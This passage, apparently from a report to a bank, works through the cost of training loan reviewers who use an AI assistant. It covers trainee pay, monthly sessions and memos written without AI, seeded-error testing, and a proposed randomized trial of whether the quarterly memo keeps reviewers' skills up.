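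A trainee paid $40 an hour costs $4,800 a month, or about $115,000 over two years, assuming the trainee's work is worth nothing. If an untrained successor would perform like a clerk, the bank would miss about two more errors a month for each such reviewer, which would cost it roughly $10,500 a month. Training one reviewer therefore pays for itself within 11 months, or 15 if the bank counts the trainees who drop out. If a tenth of reviewers leave each year, most stay much longer than 15 months.

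The 23 current reviewers and specialists need less training. Each could attend a two-hour session on past loans every month and write one memo without AI every quarter. Together with the 100 seeded memos the bank already runs, this would maintain every skill the bank can test. The sessions and memos would take 92 hours a month, less than one full-time job, and cost about $7,400. Reviewers would have to catch one or two more errors a month to cover the cost. When the vendor updates the assistant, the bank should spend the next session on the new version's errors.

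Because the evidence that experts lose their skills is weak, the bank should test whether the quarterly memo helps. It could randomly assign half of its reviewers to write one. Over a year, each half would review about 600 seeded errors, enough to reveal a difference in detection rates of seven or eight percentage points. Differences between individual reviewers would make the result less certain. If the two halves perform equally well, the bank can drop the memo and spend the time on paired reviews with trainees.
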